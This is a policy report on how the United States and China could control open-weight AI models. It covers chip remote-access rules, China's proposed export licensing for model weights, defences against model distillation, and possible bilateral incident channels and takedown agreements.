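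Chinese officials reject the accusation that their companies succeed by stealing. On 19 October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attributed the companies' progress to sustained investment in research. A week later the ministry proposed rules that would let it punish foreigners who steal Chinese trade secrets. After new American chip restrictions in November, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

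By mid-October the government had not blacklisted Chinese developers for distillation or banned their models from the commercial market. Even the House committees' report in November recommended bans only for government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It also proposed a ban on spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models.

### Where export controls can still work

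Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A chokepoint is a stage a product must pass through and somebody can close. Public weights no longer have one, because anyone with a copy can share it.

The United States once tried to control the weights themselves through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the government would normally have refused applications for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered some foreign models trained in facilities built around American chips.

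The export licence requirement did not cover published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. Requiring a licence can stop a company from sending a secret file abroad, but it is of no practical use once anyone can download the file. As a result, developers needed permission to send weights privately to trusted partners in many countries, but not to publish them for the whole world.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed it in November 2026. The June order was therefore the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, although it had written such controls 17 months earlier.

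The November rule focuses on chips, which are much easier to control than files. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but some of these companies had been renting them in other countries. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence if they know a data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already has.

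The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. VOA puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. RUSI estimated that K3 can run on eight, so a Chinese company could run about 40 copies without reaching the limit.

Training a new model takes far more. At 16 bits per number, the limit allows 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Chinese training runs. If the chips reached half their top speed, one such run would take:

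2 × 10²⁵ / (0.5 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 53 million seconds, or about 20 months

The rule could therefore considerably delay the next K3 if its developer depends on rented foreign chips. But a company might spread its work over several data centres, since the limit counts them together only if they share computing resources or workloads. It could also use chips inside China or smuggled ones. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others because of the risk that chips would reach unauthorised users.

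Closed developers control access to their own models, which gives them another chokepoint. If Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, better detection could slow them. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic wants other American companies to do the same, because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected service.

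Chip controls and these defences work slowly and affect models that don't exist yet. They also affect harmless models as much as dangerous ones, because a chip supplier can't know what a future model will be able to do.

### What China could control

The Chinese government can act where the United States can't, because it has authority over Chinese developers before they upload their weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls that would require a licence for the core technology, including the weights, of any model that meets one of three conditions:

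- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects

No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition by 20 October, but K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, meets the second. The proposal would also ban outright the export of certain AI technology for writing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure.

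The proposal in its present form would probably not stop many open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, so the controls would not apply to K3. For new releases, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that open-sourced technology may qualify for "automatic authorization". A ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance once a developer files, though Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found it unclear what this would mean in practice.

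According to ChinaTalk, the exemption may even encourage developers to publish large models before the final rules take effect. Moonshot, for example, had announced that it would publish K3.1 Pro, which also has more than 2 trillion weights, by 4 November.

China's export controls seem to have more to do with protecting Chinese technology than with preventing misuse abroad. But they would give the government advance notice of powerful open releases and possibly the power to refuse them, which governments elsewhere lack. Since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, but it is not settled whether uploading weights counts as a transfer. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

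### What cooperation could add

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to an American account (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). There appears to be no agreement yet on when developers may publish weights or how to remove dangerous copies.

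An incident channel could still help with open-weight models. If American researchers found that a new Chinese model could help people make a biological weapon, they could warn the developer and the Chinese authorities within hours. The developer could delete its official copy, and Chinese cloud companies could stop running the model. Both governments would have to share details that might reveal what their own experts know about weapons, and trust that a warning was not an attempt to hold back a competitor.

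Shared release thresholds would work earlier, before weights are released, and would address the fear that a careful developer will lose users to a careless one in another country. A figure of 10²⁶ operations already appears in China's proposal and, in the United States, in California's SB 53 and the former AI Diffusion Rule. But it would be a poor threshold for release, because the largest Chinese models fall well below it. A threshold based on tests of dangerous abilities, like the one Concordia AI and Z.ai propose, would be more relevant, provided each side trusted the other's tests.

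Politics makes a binding agreement unlikely for now. Trump told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi has called for more open-source cooperation, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Even without a treaty, scientists from the United States and China could compare test methods, and a few large developers could agree on tests among themselves.

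Two countries could agree that each may ask platforms in the other to take down a model. Without such an agreement, a model deleted from Hugging Face could remain on Alibaba's ModelScope, or the other way round. Governments could easily abuse this system. China has already asked GitHub to remove models, and the Xi voice model shows how a takedown can affect political speech. The agreement would need a narrow list of grounds that both countries accept, such as models made to produce child sexual abuse material, and a way for uploaders to object. Removals would also need to happen within hours of an upload, before many people had downloaded the files.
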